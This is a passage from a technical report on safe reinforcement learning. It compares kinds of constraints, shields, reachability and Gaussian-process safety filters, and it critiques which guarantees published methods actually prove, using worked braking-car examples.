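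Transforming number 5 into number 7 takes more work, because it replaces a limit on the total with limits on single steps. The proof tracks the remaining budget $\eta_h$:

$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma}$$

The total stays within $\xi$ exactly when no step costs more than the budget left at that step. For example, take a budget of 1 and no discounting:

| Step | Budget left | Cost | Within the budget left? |
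|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |

The third step fails, and the total of 1.2 is indeed over the budget. Since costs are never negative, an overspent budget cannot recover, so one failed step always means that the total fails too. (The formula printed in the lemma leaves out the cost of the step it checks. Here that would give a total of 0.7 and miss the failure. The proof uses the full sum, which is correct.)

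*Saute RL* (2022) had already applied this idea by adding the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can account for it. Its guarantee holds with probability 1, but the paper leaves violations during training as an open problem.

### Limits that depend on the policy

The survey makes a similar claim about expectations, that number 1 transforms into number 4. The proof averages both sides of the budget rule. For each policy $\pi$ taken alone, the expected total stays within $\xi$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_h] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$ at every step. However, the right-hand side changes with the policy, whereas the limits in number 4 are given.

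A problem with two steps and a budget of 1 shows why this matters:

| Costs under the policy | Total | Within the budget? | Its own step limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 1 | Yes | 1, then 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 1 | Yes | 1, then 1 |
| 1, then 1 | 2 | No | 1, then 0 |

Fixed limits that allow both of the acceptable policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow the policy with a cost of 2. No fixed limits reproduce the budget, because they apply to each step separately and the budget depends on the steps together. The transformation therefore fails under the survey's own definition. Changing the cost function does not help if the agent reaches the same state at the second step whatever it did at the first.

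The same objection applies to transforming number 5 into number 7 if the limits are fixed in advance. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the time-varying version, avoids it by assuming that the agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step. The limit can then depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. An agent can calculate its remaining budget during a run, but it cannot observe $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$, because that average includes runs other than its own. The paper's framework excludes constraints on expected total cost.

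If fixed limits on expected cost add up to no more than the budget, satisfying them still guarantees an expected total within the budget, but it excludes some acceptable policies. Limits of 0.5 and 0.5 would exclude both of the acceptable policies above. The survey calls this kind of stricter substitute a conservative approximation.

The chance of an unsafe run (number 3) is hard to constrain directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This number is never smaller than the chance that at least one step is unsafe. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) warns that the resulting policy may be much more cautious than required. Suppose a plant overheats in 2% of runs and stays too hot for five steps each time. The chance of an unsafe run is 0.02, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. Limiting the expected number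 to 0.05 would rule out this policy, even though its chance of an unsafe run is below 0.05. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds indicating that constraining the probability directly gives a better trade-off between performance and safety.

A controller that minimises cost under a limit on the chance of an unsafe run can also use the permitted failures to lower that cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows this in a task where cost measures performance separately from safety. Over 1,000 simulated runs, a standard controller had an average cost of 16.38 on safe runs and 0.96 on unsafe ones. The paper proposes optimising performance only over the runs that stay safe, which raised the average cost of unsafe runs to 6.85 and left that of safe runs almost unchanged, at 16.23.

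### Hard guarantees by induction

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels of assurance. Soft constraints steer the agent towards safety through its objective, without a formal guarantee. Probabilistic guarantees leave some chance of an unsafe action. Hard guarantees exclude unsafe actions in training and in use.

A hard guarantee relies on a safety function $\varphi(s, a)$, which equals 1 if a check verifies action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. It accepts an action only if every state that could follow is safe and has at least one verified action of its own. The proof is then a short induction:

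1. The run starts in a state that has a verified action.
2. The agent takes a verified action.
3. Whatever state follows is safe and has another verified action.
4. The agent can therefore repeat step 2, and every state in the run is safe.

Suppose the car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared chooses an action once a second. It is travelling at 20 metres per second with a wall 45 metres ahead. If it brakes for one second, it slows to 15 metres per second with 27.5 metres left and needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the check accepts braking. If it holds its speed, it has 25 metres left and needs 40 to stop, so the check rejects this action, although the car would not hit anything during that second.

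When an episode has a fixed length, the induction requires the last state to be safe but does not require a verified action there. A car that ends its episode 10 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second therefore satisfies the theorem, even though it crashes just afterwards. The definition of safety can also contain exceptions. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, in which unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count.

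Step 3 also requires a model that covers everything the real system might do. If the road may be icy and the model leaves this out, the car can hit the wall even though every action it took was verified. If the possible disturbances have no upper bound, the check may reject every action, and the designer has to accept a probabilistic guarantee.

### From one step to a whole run

Even when each step is very likely to be safe, a long run can be likely to include an unsafe step. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

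In practice the steps are rarely independent, so a per-step safety probability of 0.999 is of little use on its own for predicting how many whole runs will be safe. The average failure rate per step is the same whether one run in 1,000 is unsafe at every step, which leaves 99.9% of runs safe, or every run is unsafe at exactly one of its 1,000 steps, which leaves none safe.

The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the failure probabilities of the steps. This inequality, called the union bound, is the one behind the expected-count substitute, and it holds however failures at different steps depend on each other. To guarantee at least a 99% chance of no failure over 1,000 steps, a designer can therefore require a failure probability of at most $0.01 / 1{,}000 = 0.00001$ per step.

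| Failure rate per step | Safe runs of 1,000 steps, if steps are independent | Guaranteed by the union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% |

A theorem can avoid this multiplication if its probability applies to the model as a whole. MASE, by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, estimates the cost of each action with an error band. Its guarantee assumes that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the bands contain the true costs of all state-action pairs at once. If they do, every action whose worst-case cost is within the limit is safe. With $\delta = 0.01$, a run of any length is then safe with probability at least 99%. If the probability applied to each band separately, the designer would need the union bound again. MASE also updates its bands as it learns, so the guarantee depends on whether $\delta$ covers one set of bands or all of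 them. When no action's worst-case cost is within the limit, the agent makes an emergency stop. The guarantee assumes that this stop is always available and returns the agent to its starting state.

### Shields that accept some risk

A shield blocks or replaces actions not verified as safe. A classical shield allows no risk, which can leave the agent with few actions, because many actions have a tiny chance of leading to a bad state. Probabilistic shields allow some chance of reaching a bad state. They are meant to keep this chance at or below a limit $\nu$, but standard ones do not guarantee it.

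Under this relaxation, an ideal shield may not exist. Such a shield would make every policy meet the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. One exists when $\nu = 0$, but for any $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) constructs a five-state problem in which no shield can do both.

Their example with $\nu = 0.5$ works like a coin toss that sends the agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe action and a risky action that always leads to the bad state.

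| Action in the left room | Action in the right room | Chance of the bad state | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

The shield observes only the room the agent enters. If it blocks the risky action on the left, it interferes with the policy in the first row. If it blocks the risky action on the right, it interferes with the policy in the second row. If it blocks neither, it fails to stop the policy in the last row.

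The paper offers several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour in the other room, so it permits both risky actions and breaks the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks both. A saturated shield permits, say, only the risky action on the left, and permitting any more policies would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues use recorded choices to build shields that approach this type, and update them between episodes. Updating during an episode can break the guarantee, even if every shield along the way is safe. In the example, the shield would learn to permit the risky action on whichever side the run goes, so every run would end badly.

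In one of their tests, a device controlled by an agent that ignores safety serves requests until its battery runs out. Without a shield, the agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479. An older kind of probabilistic shield, which compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one, did not change this probability. With a limit of 0.05, the new shield built between episodes reduced it to 0.047 and allowed 84% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for a shield that tolerates no risk. In a drone task with an agent that acted at random, however, these last two shields both allowed about 72%.

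These proofs assume that the designer knows every transition probability. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption. Their method samples every action in every state, computes an interval for each transition probability, and builds a shield from these intervals. They prove that every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit even under the worst probabilities in the intervals, and that an agent using the shield can earn nearly as much reward as the best safe policy.

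This is consistent with the five-state result because their agent gives the shield more information. Along with each action, it specifies how much risk to allow in each state that may follow. In the coin-toss example, it could allocate 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or 0.5 to each, since both average 0.5. The shield would reject an allocation of 1 to each. With these allocations, the shield no longer has to predict what the agent would do in the other room. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already given a strict guarantee throughout learning for finite problems, but it required known safety dynamics.

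Under the robust guarantee, the chance of a violation stays within the limit if all the intervals contain the true values, which they do with a chosen confidence (95% in the experiments). To reach 95% by the union bound, each interval in a problem with 1,000 possible transitions must be correct with probability 99.995%. The method also requires a finite description of the states relevant to safety, and the designer must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have, because no amount of sampling can prove that an unseen transition never happens. The result about reward has further conditions, including some slack between the limit and the lowest risk that the shield can certify.

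In the experiments, a shield that used single estimates instead of intervals often broke the limit when the sample size was small or moderate. The robust shields stayed within the limit, but in some cases there were too few samples to build one.

A shield's guarantee can also hold only on average. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that keeps actions safe in expectation. Its bound on expected cost during training depends on the accuracy of a learned critic.

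### Questions to ask of a theorem

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a sequence of policy updates. Answering only "yes" to whether the method has a safety guarantee can leave out many details of that result.

- Over which steps does it hold? In the version for collision avoidance, the system must stay in a safe set for an entire episode of fixed length.
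- Over which runs? Each policy may fail in a share $\delta$ of its runs. With $\delta = 0.05$, 1,000 updates and 100 runs per update, about 5,000 unsafe runs in training would be consistent with the constraint.
- Over which training iterations? The result covers all $K$ updates if the initial policy is safe. Otherwise the violation shrinks towards a small margin, which depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates.
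- With what probability? At least $1 - K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the permitted chance of a large sampling error at one update. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, $\bar\delta$ must be 0.00001. Even then, the constraint holds only up to the same margin, unless the designer tightens the limit to compensate.
- Does it apply to the algorithm that the researchers actually ran? The number of runs the theorem requires grows with the number of policy parameters. For 10,000 parameters, an error tolerance of 0.1 and gradient estimates bounded by 1, the formula gives about 44 million runs per update. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments, which led to policies for a humanoid robot and a drone, do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The robots' behaviour is evidence about the practical method, but the theorem does not cover it.

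Some gaps between theory and implementation do not affect safety. In the robust-shielding experiments, a heuristic decides how the agent allocates its risk. The safety proof covers every allocation that the shield allows, so a poor heuristic can reduce the reward but cannot break the safety limit. The experiments alone would be weak evidence of safety, because each estimate of the violation rate uses only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 were safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be 18%.

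## What must be known about the system and how the constraint is evaluated

A safety proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. These assumptions also limit how a method can evaluate the constraint. For example, a designer who has neither equations nor a simulator must learn from data what an action will do, and any errors in what is learned carry over into the safety check.

### Why the current cost is not enough

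Take again the car that is 30 metres from a wall at a speed of $v = 20$ metres per second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it will crash even if it brakes at once with its full deceleration of $b = 5$ metres per second squared. Its speed at the wall will be

$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2b \cdot \text{gap}} = \sqrt{400 - 300} = 10 \text{ metres per second}$$

The car crashes two seconds later, and the cost is zero until then. Checking the cost one step ahead doesn't help much, because after one second of full braking the cost is still zero, although the car is 12.5 metres from the wall and moving at 15 metres per second.

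The check therefore needs a quantity that reflects what can still happen. One option is an energy function $\phi$, a formula with two properties:

1. Every state with $\phi(s) \le 0$ satisfies the constraint.
2. From every state with $\phi(s) \le 0$, at least one available action leads to another state with $\phi \le 0$.

If a controller always takes such an action, the system stays inside the set. Control theorists call this forward invariance. The braking distance minus the gap, $\phi = v^2/(2b) - \text{gap}$, has both properties. Its value is 10 for this car, so the car is outside the set.

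The second property is easy to miss. A two-second rule, $\phi = 2v - \text{gap}$, lacks it. At 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the wall, $\phi$ is 0. Even with full braking, after one second the speed is 15, the gap is 22.5 and $\phi$ is 7.5, so the car has left the set. This car still stops just in time, but at 30 metres per second the rule allows a gap of 60 metres when the car needs 90 to stop. A four-second rule works for speeds up to 20 metres per second, but at that speed it requires a gap of 80 metres when 40 would be enough.

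The other option is a reachability value. It starts from a function $l(s)$ that is zero or positive when the constraint holds, such as the gap to the wall. The value $V(s)$ is the lowest $l$ that the system will ever reach if the controller acts as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{controls}} \ \min_{t \ge 0} \ l(s_t)$$

At 30 metres, $V = 30 - 40 = -10$, if the car is modelled as continuing through the wall. At least one sequence of actions avoids a violation exactly when $V \ge 0$, so the states that meet this condition form the largest set in which the system can stay safe. A hand-written energy function may mark only part of that set, but computing $V$ takes far more work than writing down a formula.

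### Routes of evaluation

The survey's table lists five ways to find out whether an action or policy meets the constraint. The last column applies each to the car at 30 metres.

| Route | What the method computes | What it needs | Example | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cost | A given formula at the current or next state | The formula, and equations for the next state | ShieldNN | Cost 0, passes; energy function 10, fails |
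| One-step simulation | A given formula at a simulated next state | A simulator | ISSA | Energy function still 10 after a second of braking, fails |
| Reachable set | Every state the system could reach under a plan | Equations and bounds on their error | RTS | With a deceleration of 4 to 6, stops after 33 to 50 metres, fails |
| Learned cost or critic | The next safety reading, or the future cost of an action | Data | SafeLayer; CSC | Depends on the data and the discount |
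| Learned state value | The future cost from a state under the current policy | Data | SSAC | Depends on the data and the discount |

Even a perfectly trained critic can rate the car as safe when it can no longer avoid the wall. Suppose a crash costs 1, the agent makes ten decisions a second and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The crash happens on the twentieth transition, so its discounted cost is $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14, which is below a limit of 0.2. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 gives a discounted cost of about 0.83, which exceeds the limit. The reachability value above does not have this problem, because it uses the worst moment instead of a discounted sum.

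The survey's table also lists RL-CBF, MIND and UAISSA under "learned cost", but these methods apply a known energy function to a predicted next state. They learn how the system moves in order to make that prediction, so the errors that matter are those in the learned model of the system.

### The assumptions in order of strength

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) claims safety guarantees without a prior model of the dynamics or the safety function, so its guarantees must rest on some other assumption, such as smoothness. A reader who classifies the method should look for that assumption.

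Known equations are the strongest starting point because they let a designer work out before training which states are safe and prove that a safe action always exists. The proof fails if the real machine differs from the equations. If worn brakes slow the car at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it needs 50 metres to stop. A check that assumes 5 still passes the car at 45 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. Krasowski and colleagues require only that the model cover everything the real system might do, so "between 4 and 6" is a better assumption than "exactly 5", though it makes the car more cautious. Recorded braking tests can show that this range is too narrow, but no number of tests can prove that it is wide enough. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes explicit equations as rare outside controlled environments with known physics.

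If a method assumes a perfect simulator, it can test a proposed action without equations. The simulator shows outcomes only for the states and actions someone tries, so proving that every state has a safe action requires a further argument. In practice, a simulator can be wrong in the same ways as equations, and its errors are harder to find because there is no formula to inspect. The designer can check for errors by replaying actions recorded on the real machine and comparing the outcomes. If the black box is the real machine itself, queries can be expensive or dangerous.

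If a designer who has only data assumes that the learned model is exact, they can use it as if the equations were known. Testing can't prove that the model is exact, although it can show that it isn't. The model can have a low average error on test data and still have a large error in a rare state, such as when a car is on ice. Assuming a bound on the error, as in the next case, is more useful.

Calibrated uncertainty lets a method plan for the worst end of the model's error band and obtain a probabilistic guarantee. The difficulty is choosing the width. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a known sufficient condition for Gaussian processes, in which the band for each of $n_x$ state variables extends $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations on either side:

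$$\sqrt{\beta} = B + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + \sigma^{-2}K) + 2\ln(n_x/\delta)}$$

$B$ is a bound on how complicated the unknown function is, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $K$ describes how similar the data points are to one another, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With $B = 1$, a determinant term of 10, two state variables and $\delta = 0.01$, the band extends about 5.5 standard deviations, whereas the safe exploration experiments described earlier used 2. The designer must also supply $B$, which cannot be measured directly.

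Calibration can be checked by counting how many new measurements fall inside their bands, although a good count is weak evidence about states that nobody measured. Some theorems need more than calibration. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also assumes that the uncertainty about future states is close to Gaussian, and reports that this broadly held in most of its test environments. A method can also measure the model's errors during operation. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) maintains a bound $\Gamma$ on the one-step prediction error and accepts an action only if the predicted safety margin exceeds $2L\Gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the margin changes with the state. If $L = 1$ and the error bound is 0.5 metres, the predicted margin must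 exceed 1 metre. The paper adds that guaranteeing zero risk would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

Lipschitz continuity, a bound on how fast the system's behaviour changes, lets a method extend its conclusions from the points it checked to those in between. It fails where behaviour changes abruptly, such as at the edge of an icy patch or when a robot's foot touches the ground. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that the bound, called the Lipschitz constant, is known, and notes that estimating one from data can be fairly intuitive. The survey calls Lipschitz continuity hard to verify. Both can be true because the steepest change in the data gives only a lower limit on the true constant. In the rover example, the first two cells had safety values of 2.0 and 1.6, which suggests a constant of 0.4 per metre. With that constant, the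 check accepts cell 6, four metres from cell 2, because $1.6 - 4 \times 0.4 = 0$, but the cell's true value is −0.5.

SafeLayer assumes linear costs, meaning that the next safety reading equals the current one plus a term proportional to the action. This makes correcting an unsafe action a short calculation. The assumption fails when an obstacle is straight ahead and steering left or right is safe but going straight is not, because no linear function of the steering angle is low at both ends and high in the middle. A designer can test the assumption by varying the action in one state and plotting the readings. Linearity is a stronger condition than Lipschitz continuity, but it comes later in the list only because it concerns an action's effect on one safety reading instead of the whole dynamics.

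A safe starting policy gives the least information about how the system works. The learner can start from it and fall back on it, but it may be safe only in a small region or only under the conditions in which it was tested. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires a policy that is safe under every model the initial uncertainty allows, which can be checked by calculation if the set of models is right. Related methods assume a recovery policy, a reset or an emergency action. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that such mechanisms may be unrealistic in many physical systems. An aeroplane in flight, for example, cannot stop as a car usually can.

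### Reachability with a disturbance learned from data

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combines approximate equations with calibrated uncertainty. The method, which the survey's table lists as HJB with the date 2018, intervenes in the learning algorithm only when the system is about to leave a computed safe set or when new data cast doubt on that set.

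The method begins by splitting the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d(x))$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the control, and $f$ is a known function. The disturbance $d(x)$ stands for everything the equations leave out. It is unknown, but the method assumes it is Lipschitz and depends only on the state. The designer supplies an initial range $\hat{D}(x)$ for it.

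The next step treats safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the lowest future value of $l$ as high as possible, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst disturbance in the range. The solution comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

$$\min\left\{ l(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u} \min_{d \in \hat{D}(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,u,d) \right\} = 0$$

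A computer calculates $V$ on a grid of states, working backwards from a final time $T$, where $V = l$. The first term in the bracket prevents $V$ from exceeding $l$, since the lowest value of $l over the whole future can't be higher than its value now. The second term describes how $V$ changes under the best control and the worst disturbance. As $T$ grows, $V$ inside the safe set stops depending on time and becomes the reachability value.

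The learner may take any action while $V(x) > 0$. Otherwise, the safety controller intervenes with the action that raises $V$ the most in the worst case.

Suppose the car's brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, give or take 1. In the worst case the car decelerates at 4 and needs 50 metres to stop, so the safety controller takes over 50 metres from the wall. As the car drives, the method compares measured accelerations with those the equations predict, and a Gaussian process turns the differences into a new range for each state. If the range shrinks to 0.2 on either side, the worst case is 4.8, and the learner keeps control until the wall is about 42 metres away.

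The risk is that the new range is too narrow. Recomputing $V$ can take seconds or minutes, so between updates the method tracks the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies in the range:

$$\lambda(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(d(x) \in \hat{D}(x) \mid \text{all data so far}\big)$$

For example, suppose the estimate was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the range was the central 95%, from −0.196 to 0.196. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.15 and the standard deviation stays the same, $\lambda$ falls from 0.95 to about 0.68. If the threshold is 0.8, the safety controller would take over even if $V$ were still positive.

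The 95% applies to each state separately, so it is not the probability that the whole safe set is right. Fisac and colleagues prove that the range only has to contain the true disturbance at every state on one surface $V = \alpha$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and the current value of $V$, because the system would have to cross that surface to become unsafe. Their stronger rule tracks the probability that such a surface exists. The numerical methods they cite can evaluate such joint probabilities for only about 25 points at a time, and the calculation may be too slow for a robot's on-board computer. The flights therefore used $\lambda$, which guarantees only that, with at least that probability, the safety value does not fall locally.

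In tests of the method, small quadrotor helicopters learned to follow a target height. In one flight the learner started with all its weights at zero, so the vehicle fell. The safety controller stopped the fall near the floor with full thrust and kept intervening. After about 40 seconds the learner could climb on its own, and after 60 it roughly followed its target. The interventions slowed the learning, because flight under the safety controller provides little data on the effects of the learner's own commands.

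In another flight, a disturbance range computed from only ten seconds of data was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The vehicle measured disturbances near the edge of the range, and the confidence check kept it away from the ground until a better model was ready. In the last test, a fan came on 45 seconds into the flight. The vehicle hit the ground repeatedly without the confidence check and avoided the disturbed air with it. The proofs do not cover disturbances that change over time, as the fan's did, so this result is evidence only about how the method performs in practice.

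The method therefore needs only the form of the equations and a range for their error, which is a weaker assumption than the "white-box dynamics" listed in the survey's table. The number of state variables is a harder restriction. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both reachability analysis and Gaussian processes scale poorly as variables are added, and their quadrotor model had only two, height and vertical speed.

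### Learned reachability values

Instead of computing $V$ on a grid, a designer can train a neural network to approximate it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews methods that do this through reinforcement learning. But a learned value may be wrong. For example, a network might assign the doomed car a value of +2 instead of −10.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) bounds this error with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to bound the next one. In the simplest version, the designer runs the learned policy from 99 randomly chosen states, compares each predicted value with the outcome, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The next run's error then has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error. This guarantee holds only if the next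 starting state comes from the same distribution as the test states, so testing a car on dry roads gives no guarantee for driving on ice.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the bound during operation. After each step, its method compares the learned value with an updated one based on the next state and changes the threshold for switching to the safe policy. The guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe, so it isn't state-wise under this report's classification. It allows several such actions in a row and doesn't count dangerous actions that the function wrongly classifies as safe.

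Formal verification can check a learned safe set more rigorously. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) gives the conditions a learned action-value function must satisfy for the controller to be able to stay inside its safe set, and a procedure for proving that they hold. The proof applies to the trained network, so it doesn't depend on the training being reliable.

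### UAISSA: a safety index on a learned model

Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, use neither equations nor a simulator during training. Their method, UAISSA, learns the dynamics from recorded transitions before reinforcement learning begins, and then checks every action against a safety index:

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^n - d^n - k\dot{d}$$

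Here $d$ is the distance to danger, not a disturbance. $\dot{d}$ is the rate at which that distance grows, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are adjustable parameters. The main theorem sets $\sigma = 0$ and $n = 1$. For the car with $d_{\min} = 0$, the index is then $kv - \text{gap}$, the "$k$-second rule" from above. The choice of $k$ matters because the car could run out of safe actions with $k = 2$ but not with $k = 4$.

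Since the true next state is unknown, UAISSA uses an upper bound on the index there:

$$U(x,u) = \phi(\mu(x,u)) + L_\phi\, \beta\, \sigma_f(x,u)$$

The Gaussian process predicts the next state $\mu$, with an error of at most $\beta\sigma_f$, and $L_\phi$ limits how much the index can change per unit of error. An action passes if $U < \max\{\phi(x) - \eta, 0\}$. Inside the safe set, this keeps the index below zero. Outside it, the index must fall by at least a small amount $\eta$ or drop below zero.

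Suppose the car uses the four-second rule, for which $L_\phi = 4$. The model predicts that one second of braking will leave the car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 63 metres, so the predicted index is $60 - 63 = -3$. If the combined error in speed and gap is at most 0.5, then $U = -3 + 4 \times 0.5 = -1$, and braking passes. If the error could be as large as 1, then $U = -3 + 4 \times 1 = 1$, and braking fails even though it is the safest action available.

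A method that rejects every action is useless, so most of the theory concerns the offline stage, which is meant to ensure that at least one action always passes:

1. Place a grid over the state space.
2. At each grid state, search for an action that increases $\dot{d}$ by a sufficient amount. For the car, this means braking hard enough.
3. Record the state, the action and the next state, and fit the Gaussian process to these records.
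4. Check whether the grid is fine enough for conclusions at the grid points to hold between them. If it is not, shrink the spacing and start again.
5. Compute a lower limit for $k$ from the data and choose a value above it.

The survey's table lists only Lipschitz dynamics as the assumption. The proof also needs deterministic dynamics, noise-free measurements, calibrated error bands, and an action in every state that increases $\dot{d}$. The designer must know or estimate the Lipschitz constants. The grid covers the whole state space, including states outside the safe set, so collecting the data on a real machine would require visiting dangerous states. The "in-training" safety therefore does not cover data collection before training.

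Another problem with step 4 is that its loop might never end. Zhao and colleagues state that the extra margins for the gaps between grid points vanish as the spacing $\tau$ shrinks, but their bound on the model's uncertainty in those gaps contains the square root of the product of $\tau$ and the number of grid points. In four dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 16, so this product grows eightfold and the bound gets larger. The printed formula therefore does not support the claim, although a tighter bound may repair the argument, since more data can only reduce the uncertainty of a Gaussian process.

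By the theorem, if $\phi \le 0$ now, then $\phi \le 0$ at the next step with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The experiment uses an error bound that is meant to hold for all states at once with probability 99%. If it does, the guarantee covers the whole run, not just one step.

That experiment used a simulated two-joint arm near a wall. Its state has four variables, the angle and speed of each joint. The search ended with a spacing of 0.174, which gave 2,516 samples and $k = 2.54$. Every sampled state had a safe action with this $k$, but many had none with $k = 0.1$. This is better evidence than the runs, which lasted two seconds (2,000 steps of one millisecond). At the speed limit of 0.1 radians per second, a joint can turn only about 11 degrees in that time.

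### The cost of covering the state space

The arm needed so few samples because its joint speeds span a range of only 0.2, barely wider than the grid spacing. Most systems need more values per variable. With 20 points per dimension, the number of samples is 20 raised to the number of dimensions:

| State variables | Grid points | Collection time at ten samples a second | Memory for the Gaussian process's matrix |
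|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 40 seconds | 1.3 megabytes |
| 4 | 160,000 | 4.4 hours | 205 gigabytes |
| 6 | 64 million | 74 days | 33 petabytes |

The last column assumes that Gaussian-process regression takes its standard form, which compares every data point with every other, and that each entry takes eight bytes. Six variables can describe a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions, but not its orientation as well. The method of Fisac and colleagues also uses a grid, but its grid points require computation, whereas each point in UAISSA's grid requires a measurement of the system.

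For larger problems, Zhao and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a deep approximation that can handle more data. They state that the error bound then no longer holds, so the method loses its theoretical guarantee. On two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tests, the modified method had about 1% as many violations as PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm without safety constraints, and earned comparable rewards. SafeLayer, which also learns from offline data, failed to reduce violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its assumption of linear costs and its lack of an error bound. The "yes" for UAISSA in the survey's table therefore applies to the version tested on the arm, not the one tested on Safety Gym.

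## Enforcement by sampling or replacing actions

When an action fails the safety check, the method needs a rule for choosing what to execute instead. The simplest is rejection sampling, which redraws actions from the policy until one passes the check. If each draw passes with probability $p$, this takes $1/p$ draws on average. With $p = 5\%$, the average is 20 draws, and about 36% of loops need more.

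The share is often smallest close to danger. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, chooses an action once a second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its policy is equally likely to propose any acceleration from −5 to 5, and the check accepts a proposal if the car could still stop in time one second later.

| Distance to the wall | Braking needed to pass | Share that passes | Average draws | Chance that 100 draws all fail |
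|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Any, or none | 50% | 2 | Negligible |
| 45 m | At least 3.63 | 14% | 7 | Negligible |
| 42 m | At least 4.44 | 5.6% | 18 | 0.3% |
| 41 m | At least 4.72 | 2.8% | 35 | 5.6% |
| 40 m | Exactly 5 | 0% | No limit | 100% |

At 40 metres a safe action exists, but random draws from a continuous range have zero probability of selecting it. At 39 metres no action passes the safety check. The loop would never end in either case, so any working version needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback.

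### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use this loop with a safety critic $Q_C(s,a)$ that estimates the probability of a future failure. Their method, CSC, needs no model of the system, only a yes-or-no failure signal. They acknowledge that an agent learning purely from this signal must fail a few times.

The critic is meant to overestimate risk. Ordinary training pulls each estimate towards a target computed from recorded transitions. CSC adds a term with weight $\alpha$ that raises the estimates of actions the current policy would choose and lowers those of recorded actions. If the critic can fit every action separately, one update gives

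$$Q_C(a) = \text{target}(a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)} - 1\right)$$

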